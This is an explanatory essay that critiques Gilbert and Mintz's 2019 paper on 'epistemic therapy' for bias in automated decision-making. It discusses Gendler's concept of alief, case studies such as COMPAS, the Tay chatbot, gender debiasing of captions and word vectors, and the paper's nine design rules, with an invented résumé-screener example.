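# Gilbert and Mintz's "Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision-Making"

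## The paper and the concept at its centre

*Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision-Making* is a seven-page conceptual paper on the ethics of artificial intelligence by Thomas Krendl Gilbert, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yonatan Mintz, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They presented it in Honolulu in January 2019 at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. It reports no experiment. Gilbert and Mintz argue that much of what people call bias in an AI system is a clash between the designers' gut moral reactions and the explicit claims a model produces, and that designers should examine this clash before they patch the model. They call this examination "therapy", a term they take from psychotherapy, where patients confront half-conscious material by talking it through with someone.

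The paper joined a debate about fairness in machine learning. Researchers had proposed several formal criteria, such as that a system should make errors at the same rate for every protected group, or that its predictions should not depend on race or sex. Others then proved that some of these criteria conflict. Suppose that, in two groups of 100 people, 50 in the first and 20 in the second will commit another crime. A risk tool catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It has then wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all three rates across them. Gilbert and Mintz also complain that, in debates about blame, people either talked about the model as if it were a prejudiced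 person or put all the responsibility on bad data.

Gilbert had already co-written a paper meant to widen the discussion, *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean, Gilbert and Kohli 2018). It called technical bias a problem of epistemology, meaning a problem about what counts as knowing something and what justifies acting on it. Technical bias is the distortion that arises when people make human affairs fit for a computer, and Dobbe and colleagues located it in four choices: the scale of measurement, as when Netflix replaced star ratings with likes; the features and type of model; the label that stands in for the real outcome, such as arrest records for crimes; and the errors to minimise. Each choice needs a justification, often a value judgment, so they urged practitioners to reflect on their own backgrounds and look for their blind spots. They said little about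 how people would come to notice their own blind spots. The AIES paper draws its answer from the philosophy of mind.

### Gendler's alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for a kind of mental state that she thought her colleagues had missed. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, thousands of feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who walk to the middle believe that it will hold, or they would not step onto it. Yet a newspaper reporter watched one woman cling to the glass side with one hand and to a security guard with the other. Gendler rejects the usual explanations for this sort of mismatch. A frightened visitor is not deceiving herself or anyone else, and she is not hedging against a small chance of collapse. Nor has she forgotten that the floor is solid, since she would then react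 much more strongly. She believes that she is safe, but she also has an alief, whose content Gendler gives as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

Gendler defines a typical alief as "a mental state with associatively-linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral". Features of a person's surroundings or inner state trigger it, whether or not she notices. The three components come as a bundle. For a person on the Skywalk, they are the look of a cliff edge, the fear, and the readying of the muscles for retreat, though she may well walk on. A person can also have an alief as a standing disposition that the right trigger would activate. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, describes a murky zone between the knee-jerk reflex and the carefully calculated act, and Gendler proposes alief as an account of what happens there.

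Gendler's best reply to the suggestion that the woman imagines falling is an experiment that the psychologist Paul Rozin and two colleagues published in 1990. The experimenter poured cane sugar from one container into two empty bottles while the subject watched. The subject then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The second label also had a skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. The experimenter stirred sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of Kool-Aid, and subjects showed considerable reluctance to drink from the second cup, though the effect was somewhat weaker than in an earlier study whose label said that the bottle held cyanide. The subjects did not believe that the sugar was poison, and the label gave them a reason to imagine that it wasn't. The word "cyanide" set off the bundle despite the "not".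 Gendler concludes that an alief, unlike a belief or an imagining, does not involve taking anything to be true.

This is also why an alief does not respond to evidence as a belief does. Someone who learns that one of their beliefs is false will revise it, or at least ought to. An alief rests on associations formed by past experience or ancestry, and another engineer's report on the strength of the glass does not change them. Gendler doubts that she could cross such a bridge without closing her eyes, which would remove the trigger but leave the association intact. She does think that something has gone wrong in a person whose aliefs and beliefs diverge, and it is fairly clear that she expects the alief to give way, since belief responds to how things are and alief lags behind.

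### Turning it round

Gendler calls the Skywalk reaction a belief-discordant alief, and Gilbert and Mintz swap the terms to get "alief-discordant belief". In one of their examples, an image-captioning model receives a photograph of a woman on a snowboard and outputs a caption about a man. Gilbert and Mintz read the output as expressing a proposition, roughly "only men snowboard", and call such propositions generated beliefs. The designer recoils at the caption because women also snowboard. When she wants an explanation, the easiest one is that the model is biased, much as a sexist colleague would be, so she looks for the source of the prejudice and for someone to blame.

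Gilbert and Mintz think she went wrong when she compared the system to a colleague. They define anthropomorphic bias as "the attribution of cognitive biases, emotions, or intentions to AI systems", and they want to dissolve the notion. The definition leaves out bias in the statistical sense, such as a sampling error or a misspecified model. It also makes anthropomorphic bias something that people do when they talk about machines, but elsewhere Gilbert and Mintz describe it as a fault in the systems themselves, which engineers should learn to manage and avoid.

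On Gilbert and Mintz's account, the designer's habits of reaction formed in settings where a representation, a feeling and a context belonged together. The classifier has only the data, and it combines representations without the feelings and contexts. When she applies her old reactions to its output, the result feels uncanny or offensive, and she calls that feeling "bias". She is facing an alief-discordant belief, an explicit claim from a model that goes against her gut moral reaction. On this view, she should ask which of her reactions the claim violates, where in the pipeline of data, training and people it arose, and whether the claim or the reaction ought to change, because it makes no sense to ask whether the model is prejudiced.

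Such beliefs have two sources. One is the model's output, which can imply that only men snowboard or (from a study of photographs on dating sites) that certain faces are gay. The other is the training procedure, which rests on the assumption that a classifier can learn associations impartially and arrive at the truth. People can see an offensive caption on a screen, but someone has to put the assumption of impartiality into words before anyone can object to it. The four choices that Dobbe and colleagues listed are good places to look for such assumptions. For example, if a risk tool learns from arrest records, its designers have assumed that arrests measure crime, but this can't be seen in any individual score. The second source fits the word "alief" less well than the first, because it is harder to see how an unstated assumption could set off a gut reaction.

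### Does the reversal hold?

The Skywalk visitor knows which of her two states to trust, because one of them tracks the facts. Gilbert and Mintz apply the same terms to a designer, who has no such default. A generated belief resembles a belief in being explicit and independent of anyone's mood, but nothing guarantees that it follows the evidence. Gilbert and Mintz credit Gendler with defining belief "in a strongly computational sense", as a discrete proposition that a person holds across situations and that refers to external reality. This is more their definition than hers. Gendler at first deliberately leaves belief undefined, and when she does separate it from alief and imagination, she relies on its sensitivity to reality, a feature that a classifier's output may lack.

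One could even assign the roles the other way. The captioning model produced "man" because snowboards were associated with men in its training data, even though the image plainly showed a woman. This association looks a good deal like an alief, since a surface feature triggers it and contrary evidence fails to dislodge it, though it lacks an alief's feelings and physical responses. The designer, who can see the woman, has the belief. Gilbert and Mintz come close to this view when they write that deployed systems "transpose human-generated forms of alief".

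Gilbert and Mintz can accept that neither alief nor belief now prevails by default, and probably mean to. They hold that the associations in an alief are highly arbitrary and that explicit beliefs can be just as prejudiced, so a clash between the two is a reason to investigate. That seems right, since a designer who always sided with her gut would learn nothing from a model, and always siding with the model would leave her no defence against bad data. But Gendler's version came with guidance about which state to correct, and the reversed version needs guidance from somewhere else, because the instruction to "harmonize" the two does not provide it.

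A second difficulty is that the designer's side of the clash seems to be an ordinary belief. "Women also snowboard" is a true, explicit proposition. The designer would assert it if asked and bet on it if pressed, which are two of the signs by which Gendler recognises a belief. The clash may therefore be just a disagreement, in which the caption implies one thing and the designer rightly believes another. Gilbert and Mintz make the problem worse by describing aliefs as non-propositional while giving, as their example of a moral disposition, the thought that snowboarding is something anyone can do.

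Gilbert and Mintz have a partial answer. Nobody feels sick when a model mistakes a husky for a wolf, and the snowboard caption is no more false than that, so disagreement with the model cannot fully explain the reaction to the caption. But an ordinary moral belief with an ordinary emotion attached would also explain the difference. To show an alief at work, they would need a case structured like the Skywalk, in which the designer checks the model's claim, accepts it, and still recoils. The snowboard caption cannot be such a case, because it is false and no designer will accept it.

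Gilbert and Mintz argue against talking about machines as if they had minds, yet they suggest calling classifiers "automatic belief generators". The phrase doesn't strictly fall under their definition of anthropomorphism, which mentions biases, emotions and intentions but not beliefs. They also say outright that a classifier is only a computational function and that designers are wrong to credit it with beliefs of its own. The most charitable reading is that a classifier can generate beliefs without holding them, just as a printing press can. Their closing hope for machines "that supply us with beliefs that we are more critically prepared to adopt" fits this reading, since it leaves people to decide whether to believe the output. But on this reading, an "alief-discordant belief" is something nobody believes yet. "Alief-discordant claim" would have been more accurate and would have avoided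 the suspicion of anthropomorphism.

### The critics of alief

Philosophers have disputed for years whether aliefs exist. Gilbert and Mintz adopt the concept without discussing that dispute, though some objections to Gendler do not apply to them.

The priming studies matter least, because the Skywalk and sugar-bottle examples do not depend on them, and neither does anything in the AIES paper, which cites none of the priming work. Gendler drew on experiments by the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues, in which students who had unscrambled sentences containing words like "wrinkle" and "bingo" then walked more slowly to the lift. She wrote that the basic phenomenon was "established beyond any reasonable doubt in hundreds of published studies". Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce the slow walk, and social priming of this kind became a standard example in psychology's replication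 crisis. Gendler therefore loses her evidence that alief steers a large share of everyday behaviour.

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The cases also may not share a single explanation. Perception might account for the vertigo on the glass, and imagination for the shriek in the cinema. If all of this is correct, the designer's recoil comes from a belief she has never examined or from some mixture of states. Gilbert and Mintz would then lose the term "alief", but it would still be good advice for her to examine the recoil before she touches the model.

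Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, raises a more damaging objection, because his dilemma bears on the line Gilbert and Mintz draw between designers and models. Either an alief has propositional content or it is a mere chain of associations. If it is a chain (cyanide, danger, avoid), nothing explains why the subject fears the bottle and not the window. Mandelbaum points out that people who hold a warm cup of coffee become friendlier in general, not friendlier to the cup, whereas Rozin's subjects avoided one drink in particular. Aliefs also seem to feed into inferences. Fans will pay a lot for a bandana that George Clooney has worn and much less once they hear it has been washed, as though they had reasoned that washing removes his essence. A chain of associations cannot serve as a premise in such reasoning. But if aliefs do have propositional content, it is hard to say what separates them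 from beliefs, which also come with feelings and a readiness to act.

If aliefs had propositional content, the snowboard example would work, because "women also snowboard" could be the content of an alief. But Gilbert and Mintz would then lose the contrast they rely on, between engineers' non-propositional reactions and models' propositional claims. The one possibility Mandelbaum leaves open is that aliefs with propositional content might still count as a distinct kind of state if they didn't respond to evidence. Whether designers have such aliefs is an empirical question that nobody seems to have investigated.

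Glüer and Wikforss make a related argument that if alief explains intentional action, it starts to look like irrational belief, and if it is very different from belief, what it explains no longer looks like intentional action. Alief may still explain a flinch on a glass floor, but a designer who writes a new training objective to patch a model is acting very deliberately. An alief might prompt the patch, but the explanation must also include her beliefs about what is wrong and how to fix it.

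The most serious objection comes from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008). His main example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to her black students suggest otherwise. Gendler would say that Juliet has an egalitarian belief and a racist alief. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between, so it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He argues that people reason out of habit and that their habits respond to reasons. Someone who starts parking in a new lot will, after a while, head the right way from the office without thinking about it, while explicit judgments do not always follow the evidence. If he is right, a designer's reactions cannot be cleanly separated from their beliefs. Gilbert and Mintz need that separation because they put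 alief on the human side of the clash and explicit belief on the machine's. Their diagnosis would have to change, though the therapy could survive in a looser form, as scrutiny of a designer's whole outlook.

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, takes a middle position. She accepts that aliefs are real but thinks they explain only some of the cases, because their function is to speed up reactions, whereas the function of belief is to track how things are and to guide action. Her test for sorting the cases is how the person would act and feel if she really believed the thing she denies. A hesitant visitor on the Skywalk trembles but stays and grins for the souvenir photograph, which is not how people behave when they think they are about to die, so she has an alief. A phobic visitor is terrified and does all she can to get off, and Albahari says that this visitor believes both that the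 walkway is safe and that it is dangerous. By the same test, a designer who winces at a caption and ships the model anyway has an alief. A designer who stops the release and rebuilds the training procedure is acting as she would if she believed the output was wrong. The researchers in the snowboard study, who changed how their model learns, are much closer to the second designer.

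## Three ways designers mishandle a clash between intuition and output

Gilbert and Mintz sort six systems and studies by how the designers handled the clash. In the first pair, COMPAS and Tay, nobody noticed the clash in time, and the system passively carried moral dispositions from its data or its makers. In the second pair, researchers noticed the clash and gave up their own intuitions in favor of the model's output, which Gilbert and Mintz call automatic alief falsification. In the last pair, researchers forced the model's output to match their intuitions, which Gilbert and Mintz call dogmatic reconciliation. The sorting is useful, but several of the original systems and studies don't fit their assigned categories.

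### Systems that carry moral dispositions

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire that most defendants answer when they are booked into jail. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examines two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The analysis follows 7,214 defendants for two years, counts a new arrest as reoffending, and treats any score above 4 as a warning.

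| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but scored as higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| New arrest, but scored as low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Scored as higher risk, and had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The false positive and false negative rates in the first two rows made COMPAS notorious. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had misapplied their two-year cutoff, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the rates in those two rows.

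Gilbert and Mintz charge that COMPAS turned the biases of the justice system into scores, and that its engineers should have examined where their data came from. They say it is generally agreed that the output was biased, because inputs such as education and home address correlate with race and because the training labels came from skewed arrest records. They cite ProPublica for this, but ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests and did not investigate the data behind the tool. The closest it comes is quoting a study of a different risk score, in which Canadian researchers suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. The bias was not generally agreed on either. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that the third row was the one that mattered, and the two groups are nearly equal in that row.

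The gap in false positives can't establish that the labels were biased. In ProPublica's figures, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again, and that difference alone can produce such a gap, as it did in the earlier example of two groups of 100 people. Another part of the write-up gives Gilbert and Mintz better support. Northpointe's guide says that the score predicts a new offence, but the company counted arrests in its 2009 validation study. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score based on arrests will reflect that difference, and checking it against later arrests won't reveal the problem, because those arrests are skewed in the same way. The charge that the labels were biased is therefore plausible, but the evidence Gilbert and Mintz cite for it mostly shows something else.

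In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to talk like a 19-year-old girl. It had behaved well in closed testing, but within a day a loosely organised group of users had it repeating white supremacist material, and Microsoft took it down. Gilbert and Mintz blame the engineers for assuming that the public would behave like the company's testers. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, came close to conceding this a few days later, when he wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. The criticism is fair, but the engineers' mistake was a wrong prediction about how strangers on the internet would behave, which is hard to call a moral disposition.

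### Designers who defer to the model

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, criticised the formal criteria that most researchers were then using to test whether an algorithm is fair. Their own starting point is that equally risky people should receive equal treatment. Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, and r is the probability that the defendant will commit a violent crime if released. Detention pays for itself when

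r ≥ (cost of detention) / (benefit of preventing the crime).

If preventing the crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the judge should detain everyone whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their race. Error rates will then differ between groups whose risks differ, even though the judge applies the same standard to everyone.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show what it would take to remove the difference in false positive rates. In the Broward County data, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. They blurred the black defendants' scores by grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving everyone in each group its average score. The false positive rates matched only once the scores were barely better than chance. A randomly chosen reoffender then outscored a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from about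 70%. A judge who relied on such scores would no longer be detaining the most dangerous black defendants, but people selected largely by chance.

Gilbert and Mintz accuse Corbett-Davies and Goel of assuming that "demographic parity is important" and then dropping the assumption because they failed to engage with the context of the data. Demographic parity means that the tool flags the same share of each group. The quoted words do not occur in the main text of the August 2018 version of their paper, where demographic parity is one of the criteria they criticize. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that the formal criteria have "considerable intuitive appeal", and they argue readers out of it. But they argue from statistics, economics and law, and make their central point with hypothetical groups before turning to any real defendants, so they are far from letting a classifier settle the moral question.

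The complaint about context is also wrong as it stands. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss biased labels at length and call measurement error "arguably the most important unresolved statistical challenge for algorithmic risk assessment". They point out that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can make white defendants look safer than they are, and that equalising error rates would not fix this. Their partial remedy is to predict only arrests for violent crime, where the racial make-up of those arrested roughly matches what victims report and what offenders say about themselves.

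A better objection is that the remedy covers violent crime, while the COMPAS score behind ProPublica's best-known figures predicts any new misdemeanour or felony. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede in a footnote that many tools still count drug arrests, where the evidence of racial bias is strong. So when they write that it would be misleading to call an algorithm biased for "accurately identifying existing statistical patterns", a critic can fairly ask whether the general score is accurate in that sense, since they don't show that it is.

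The journal version, which Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) published under the same title, keeps the discussion but states the remedy more cautiously. In the 2018 version, violent arrests "may not in fact suffer from substantial racial bias"; in the 2023 version, they may only suffer from less of it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also add new cases, such as car insurers who treat speeding tickets as a measure of dangerous driving although police do not ticket everyone equally. These revisions suggest that they were still thinking about where data come from.

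The other, more complicated example of deference is a study of faces, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation...*, which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then both at Stanford, published in 2018, after a preprint had caused an uproar the year before. They took 35,326 photographs from a US dating site, used an existing face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time. The equivalent figure for women was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. With five photographs per person, the classifier reached 91% for men and 83% for women.

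These percentages describe a choice between two people, one of whom is known to be gay, so they overstate how well the classifier could identify gay people in a larger group. Wang and Kosinski worked through an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men the classifier ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were.

Gilbert and Mintz charge that Wang and Kosinski first regarded physiognomy as a pseudoscience but readily gave up this view when the model's output contradicted it, and that they did not seriously consider that people choose dating photographs to signal their orientation to potential partners. The second charge is too strong. The study's abstract lists grooming among the features that the classifier used, and Wang and Kosinski themselves raised the worry about dating photographs. They argued that human judges had not found these pictures unusually revealing, and they tested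 the classifier on Facebook photographs of gay men, which it distinguished from dating-site photographs of heterosexual men 74% of the time.

Neither check settles the matter, because people also choose how to look on Facebook. Wang and Kosinski still relied on a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation, but their evidence could not separate the effect of hormones from that of beards, glasses and make-up. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell made this case in a 2018 essay, *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight respondents differed in how often they wore make-up or glasses, among other habits. They also suggested that the angle of a selfie could make a jaw or forehead look larger.

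A replication by John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, complicates both sides. For *A Replication Study* (2019), he collected 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and reached 68% for men and 77% for women with a neural network. When he blurred the pictures until little remained beyond brightness and colour, a model still reached 63% and 72%, so most of the signal doesn't seem to depend on bone structure. But his models also still worked when the same person changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, which the simplest version of the grooming explanation would not predict. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from the face and how much from presentation and lifestyle.

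This uncertainty fits the more careful part of Gilbert and Mintz's discussion of the study. They warn critics against assuming that a model can only reproduce existing stereotypes, since an unknown correlation between bone structure and orientation might exist. They want researchers to examine the claim and try to falsify it, and Leuner's work is a fair example of that.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies and public bodies from selling or using systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their sexual orientation. The ban also covers inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs and sex life, and it applies whether or not the system works. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it would probably not have stopped Wang and Kosinski.

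### Designers who force the model to agree

The snowboard caption in the previous section comes from *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). The paper's training images contained about three men for every woman, and a standard captioning model made the imbalance worse. It used the wrong gender for 34% of the women and 4% of the men. Heat maps of the pixels behind each word suggested that the model made these errors because it often chose "man" or "woman" based on a laptop or an umbrella.

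Burns and colleagues added two terms to the loss function, which a model is trained to minimise. For the first, they covered the person in each training image with a flat colour and penalised the model for any difference between the probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman", since a kitchen or a snowboard alone should not favour either word. The second term penalises the model on the original image unless it gives the correct gender word a much higher probability than the other. This term compares only those two words, so the model can still write "person". If it gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 for a picture of a woman, the penalty is small.

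The share of women the model called men fell from 34% to 13%, and the overall error rate fell from 12.8% to 7.0%. Part of the gain came from the model using neutral words more often. It now used one for more than a third of men, so the share of men it identified correctly fell from 75% to 59%.

Gilbert and Mintz object that this treats the problem as women being too rare in the data, to be fixed by predicting them as often as men in certain contexts, and does not address the idea that gender should be irrelevant there. The objection fails for this study because the model has to treat "man" and "woman" as equally likely only when it cannot see the person. This directly teaches it that a snowboard is not evidence of gender. Burns and colleagues also tried the cruder fix of showing the model equal numbers of men and women, which barely helped.

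The charge that the fix hard-codes a male/female binary does hold, since the loss function uses two gender words and each test image carries one of two labels. But Gilbert and Mintz leave out that the model can avoid choosing a gender, and that Burns and colleagues warned that it may infer gender from a dress, which some applications should not allow. Gilbert and Mintz also miss a weakness in the labels, which come from people's captions. Some captioners wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose face and body were hidden under gear. A model trained to be confident about such labels learns the annotators' stereotype along with the evidence. Burns and colleagues knew about this and built an extra test set of images in which at least four of five annotators had mentioned gender.

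The last of the six cases concerns word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), found the stereotype in their title in vectors trained on Google News. To remove it, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and extracted the main direction that these differences share. Call that direction g, with length one. For each word that ought to be neutral, with vector w, they subtracted the part that points along g and rescaled the rest to length one:

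w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

In two dimensions, let g = (1, 0), with "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (−1, 0), and put "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). The product w·g is 0.6, so the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1). The similarity of "nurse" to "she" goes from 0.6 to 0, and its similarity to "he" goes from −0.6 to 0. The method worked by its own measure, since the share of generated analogies that crowd workers judged to be gender stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%.

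The charge that the procedure treats gender as binary is hard to dispute, since the whole procedure depends on one line with "he" at one end and "she" at the other. Gilbert and Mintz say that both teams encoded "a cisgender understanding of human sexuality". That phrase confuses gender with sexuality, but the point about gender stands. They don't show that the binary caused either fix to fail at its intended purpose.

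A few months after the AIES paper, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found a more basic failure, which is that words with the same original gender lean stay close together after the correction. The two-dimensional example can't show this, because removing the gender direction leaves only one direction, while real word vectors have hundreds. "Nurse" may no longer lean towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", which leaned the same way for the same reasons. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the original vectors and used an algorithm to sort their corrected versions into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the original split with 92.5% accuracy. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the corrected words predicted the original lean of 4,000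 others with 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

This is the best evidence for the idea of dogmatic reconciliation, though Gilbert and Mintz could not have known about it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a definite intuition about what was wrong, wrote it as a formula, and corrected exactly what the formula measured. The associations that had produced the offensive analogies mostly remained.

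Chatbots show a similar pattern. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudice. The models did well when asked directly about stereotypes. But when asked to pair names with words, or to choose between two people for a task, they showed stereotypes about gender and science, as well as about race, religion and health. The eight included GPT-4, which is now generations old, so the result may not hold for the newest systems. Still, a model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it but acts on it in other tasks looks more like Gendler's visitor on the glass walkway than like the generator of explicit beliefs that Gilbert and Mintz describe.

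### Errors that nobody feels

All three failures start with how a designer responds, or fails to respond, to a clash. Of the 1,795 black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest, COMPAS had marked 805 as higher risk. That number would be the same whether everyone at Northpointe had been appalled by it or nobody had ever looked, so the defendants' complaint does not depend on anyone's perception. Gilbert and Mintz could reply that a designer's discomfort is only a way of finding such problems, but they also give the clash "ontological primacy" over the separate prejudices of people and machines, and say that the perception of bias is what makes these systems seem immoral.

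Discomfort is also an unreliable sign of bias. ProPublica found that 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who treated a high score the same way for both would therefore be too harsh on women. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute this gap to the tool ignoring gender. Most people think ignoring gender is fair, so a designer who relied on intuition would probably have approved. Northpointe did sell a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

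## The therapy as nine rules for data, models and engineers

Gilbert and Mintz define epistemic therapy as the process by which engineers identify and confront alief-discordant beliefs, but they say little more about the process itself. They describe no sessions or therapist and report no trial with a real team. A psychotherapy patient talks to someone who can notice what the patient misses. The closest equivalent in the AIES paper is a colleague who audits the model or an outside specialist who questions it. Otherwise, the therapy consists of nine design rules.

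| Part of the system | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Context-specific | The collectors record why they gathered the data and which case law guided them. A university attaches the protocol from its ethics review. |
| Data | Explicit | The collectors write down their assumptions, including why they thought an uneven sample still represented the population. |
| Data | Contestable | The data is public, so that the people it classifies can challenge it. |
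| Model | Interpretable | Qualified people can understand why the model classifies a case as it does. |
| Model | Intuitive | The trainers list the possible model choices, try to justify them, and record their assumptions in a form that is easy to change. |
| Model | Corrigible | Machine-learning specialists who took no part in the training can question the assumptions, and reject them on sufficient grounds. |
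| Engineers | Discoverable | Engineers learn about psychological bias and run double-blind checks, so that they find a clash before the public does. |
| Engineers | Tractable | Engineers know the common faults of data and training, and past cases of biased models, well enough to manage a clash. |
| Engineers | Contextual | Engineers have a healthy workplace, access to lawyers, and the emotional intelligence to handle a clash and explain it to others. |

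Some of the names can mislead. An "intuitive" model need not match anyone's gut reaction. "Corrigible" here means open to challenge by outside specialists, whereas AI safety researchers use it for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The last three adjectives describe the clash between intuition and output, not the engineers. Gilbert and Mintz also ask trainers to justify "all possible model choices". Nobody could do that literally, so the sensible reading is that trainers should write down the serious alternatives.

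The data rules rest on the idea that every dataset about people is a compromise between alief and belief. Someone felt a moral pull to collect the data, then chose categories that seemed to fit the world, but later users see neither the motive nor the reasoning. To preserve both, Gilbert and Mintz recommend datasheets for datasets, a standard set of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The questions include whether a dataset identifies groups by gender or race, whether the people in it consented, and whether anyone has studied its potential impact. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) explains that datasheets mainly serve the people who make and use datasets, but can also help policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is included.

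### Who answers and who may object

Gilbert and Mintz expect developers to break these rules. When a data rule fails, responsibility falls on model selection and training. When a model rule fails, which they call inevitable for some kinds of model, it falls on the engineers. Engineers who break their own three rules are morally, and perhaps legally, responsible for the resulting harm. They reason that people who don't know the context of their work should not blame their tools.

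This is a good way to stop excuses. A team that trains on arrest records can't blame the police for keeping poor notes. It is less good at assigning blame, because engineers do the "model selection and training", so in practice they get all of it. The chain leaves out decisions by customers and managers, such as Broward County's decision not to use the separate version of COMPAS for women, even though Gilbert and Mintz's own phrase "techno-societal infrastructure" covers all the organisational resources behind a system's decisions.

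Under the nine rules, people whom the data classifies may challenge the data, but only machine-learning specialists may challenge the model. Gilbert and Mintz hold that engineers are "not contestable in the same way that data is", because engineers contribute only aliefs, which contain no proposition to dispute. Engineers therefore carry the most responsibility but face the least challenge in advance. Even if their gut reactions contain no propositions, which the snowboard example already put in doubt, engineers also decide what a model should predict and when to release it. Anyone can state and dispute those decisions, whatever the engineer felt when she made them.

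Gilbert and Mintz want engineers to find a clash before the public does, because public discovery could mean social harm and could make the model less trustworthy. Preventing harm is a good reason to look early, but concern about trust also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. Gilbert and Mintz do warn engineers against misrepresenting a problem to the public, with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in mind. But they name peers, lawyers and researchers as the people who need to hear about an unfair classification, which may leave out the person who was classified unfairly.

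### A résumé screener

This example, including its numbers, is invented to show what the rules would require. A company trains a model on 10,000 old job applications to predict which applicants its recruiters would invite to interview. When 2,000 new people apply, the model passes the top 400 to a recruiter. These include 375 of the 1,500 applicants with unbroken careers (25%) and 25 of the 500 with a gap of a year or more (5%).

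The personnel department makes the data context-specific by recording that it kept the old applications to track how fast it filled posts, and by noting the discrimination rulings that applied to its hiring. It makes the data explicit by stating that it uses an invitation as a proxy for ability, admitting that only 600 of the 10,000 applicants had a gap, and explaining why it thought 600 were enough. The data is contestable if past applicants can inspect it. One of them might notice, for example, that the file codes parental leave as unemployment. But putting all 10,000 résumés online would expose the applicants' private lives, a conflict that Gilbert and Mintz do not discuss. A workable compromise might be to publish a description of the data and let each applicant check their own record.

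If the model is interpretable, the team can see that a gap takes 15 points off a score out of 100. Under the "intuitive" rule, the team has also listed other outcomes it could have predicted, such as performance reviews after a year, and recorded why it chose invitations. The model is corrigible if a specialist from elsewhere can ask why a gap should matter. At her request, the team checks the reviews of people the company hired and finds that those with gaps averaged 3.9 out of 5, against 3.8 for the rest. This gives her grounds to challenge the choice of label, but it isn't proof, since the recruiters may have hired only the best applicants with gaps.

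The engineers might also discover the clash through a double-blind check. Gilbert and Mintz don't say how such a check would work, but two recruiters could judge 100 applications with the dates removed and without seeing the model's scores. A colleague would then compare the two shortlists without knowing which is the model's. Suppose the recruiters shortlist 9 of the 20 applicants with gaps and the model shortlists 1. Engineers who have studied COMPAS will find this clash tractable, because they know the problem with using arrests as a proxy for crimes. They will reconsider what the model predicts before they try adding points to applicants with gaps. Adding points would be closer to dogmatic reconciliation. The "contextual" rule covers how everyone behaves in the meantime. An engineer just back from parental leave may take the ranking personally, and she should be able to say so, and consult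 a lawyer, without anyone calling her difficult.

### When the designers agree with the model

Now suppose that everyone on the team thinks a career gap shows a lack of commitment. The ranking looks right to them, so they feel no clash. Because the therapy begins with a clash, it never starts, although the model has still rejected 475 people with gaps.

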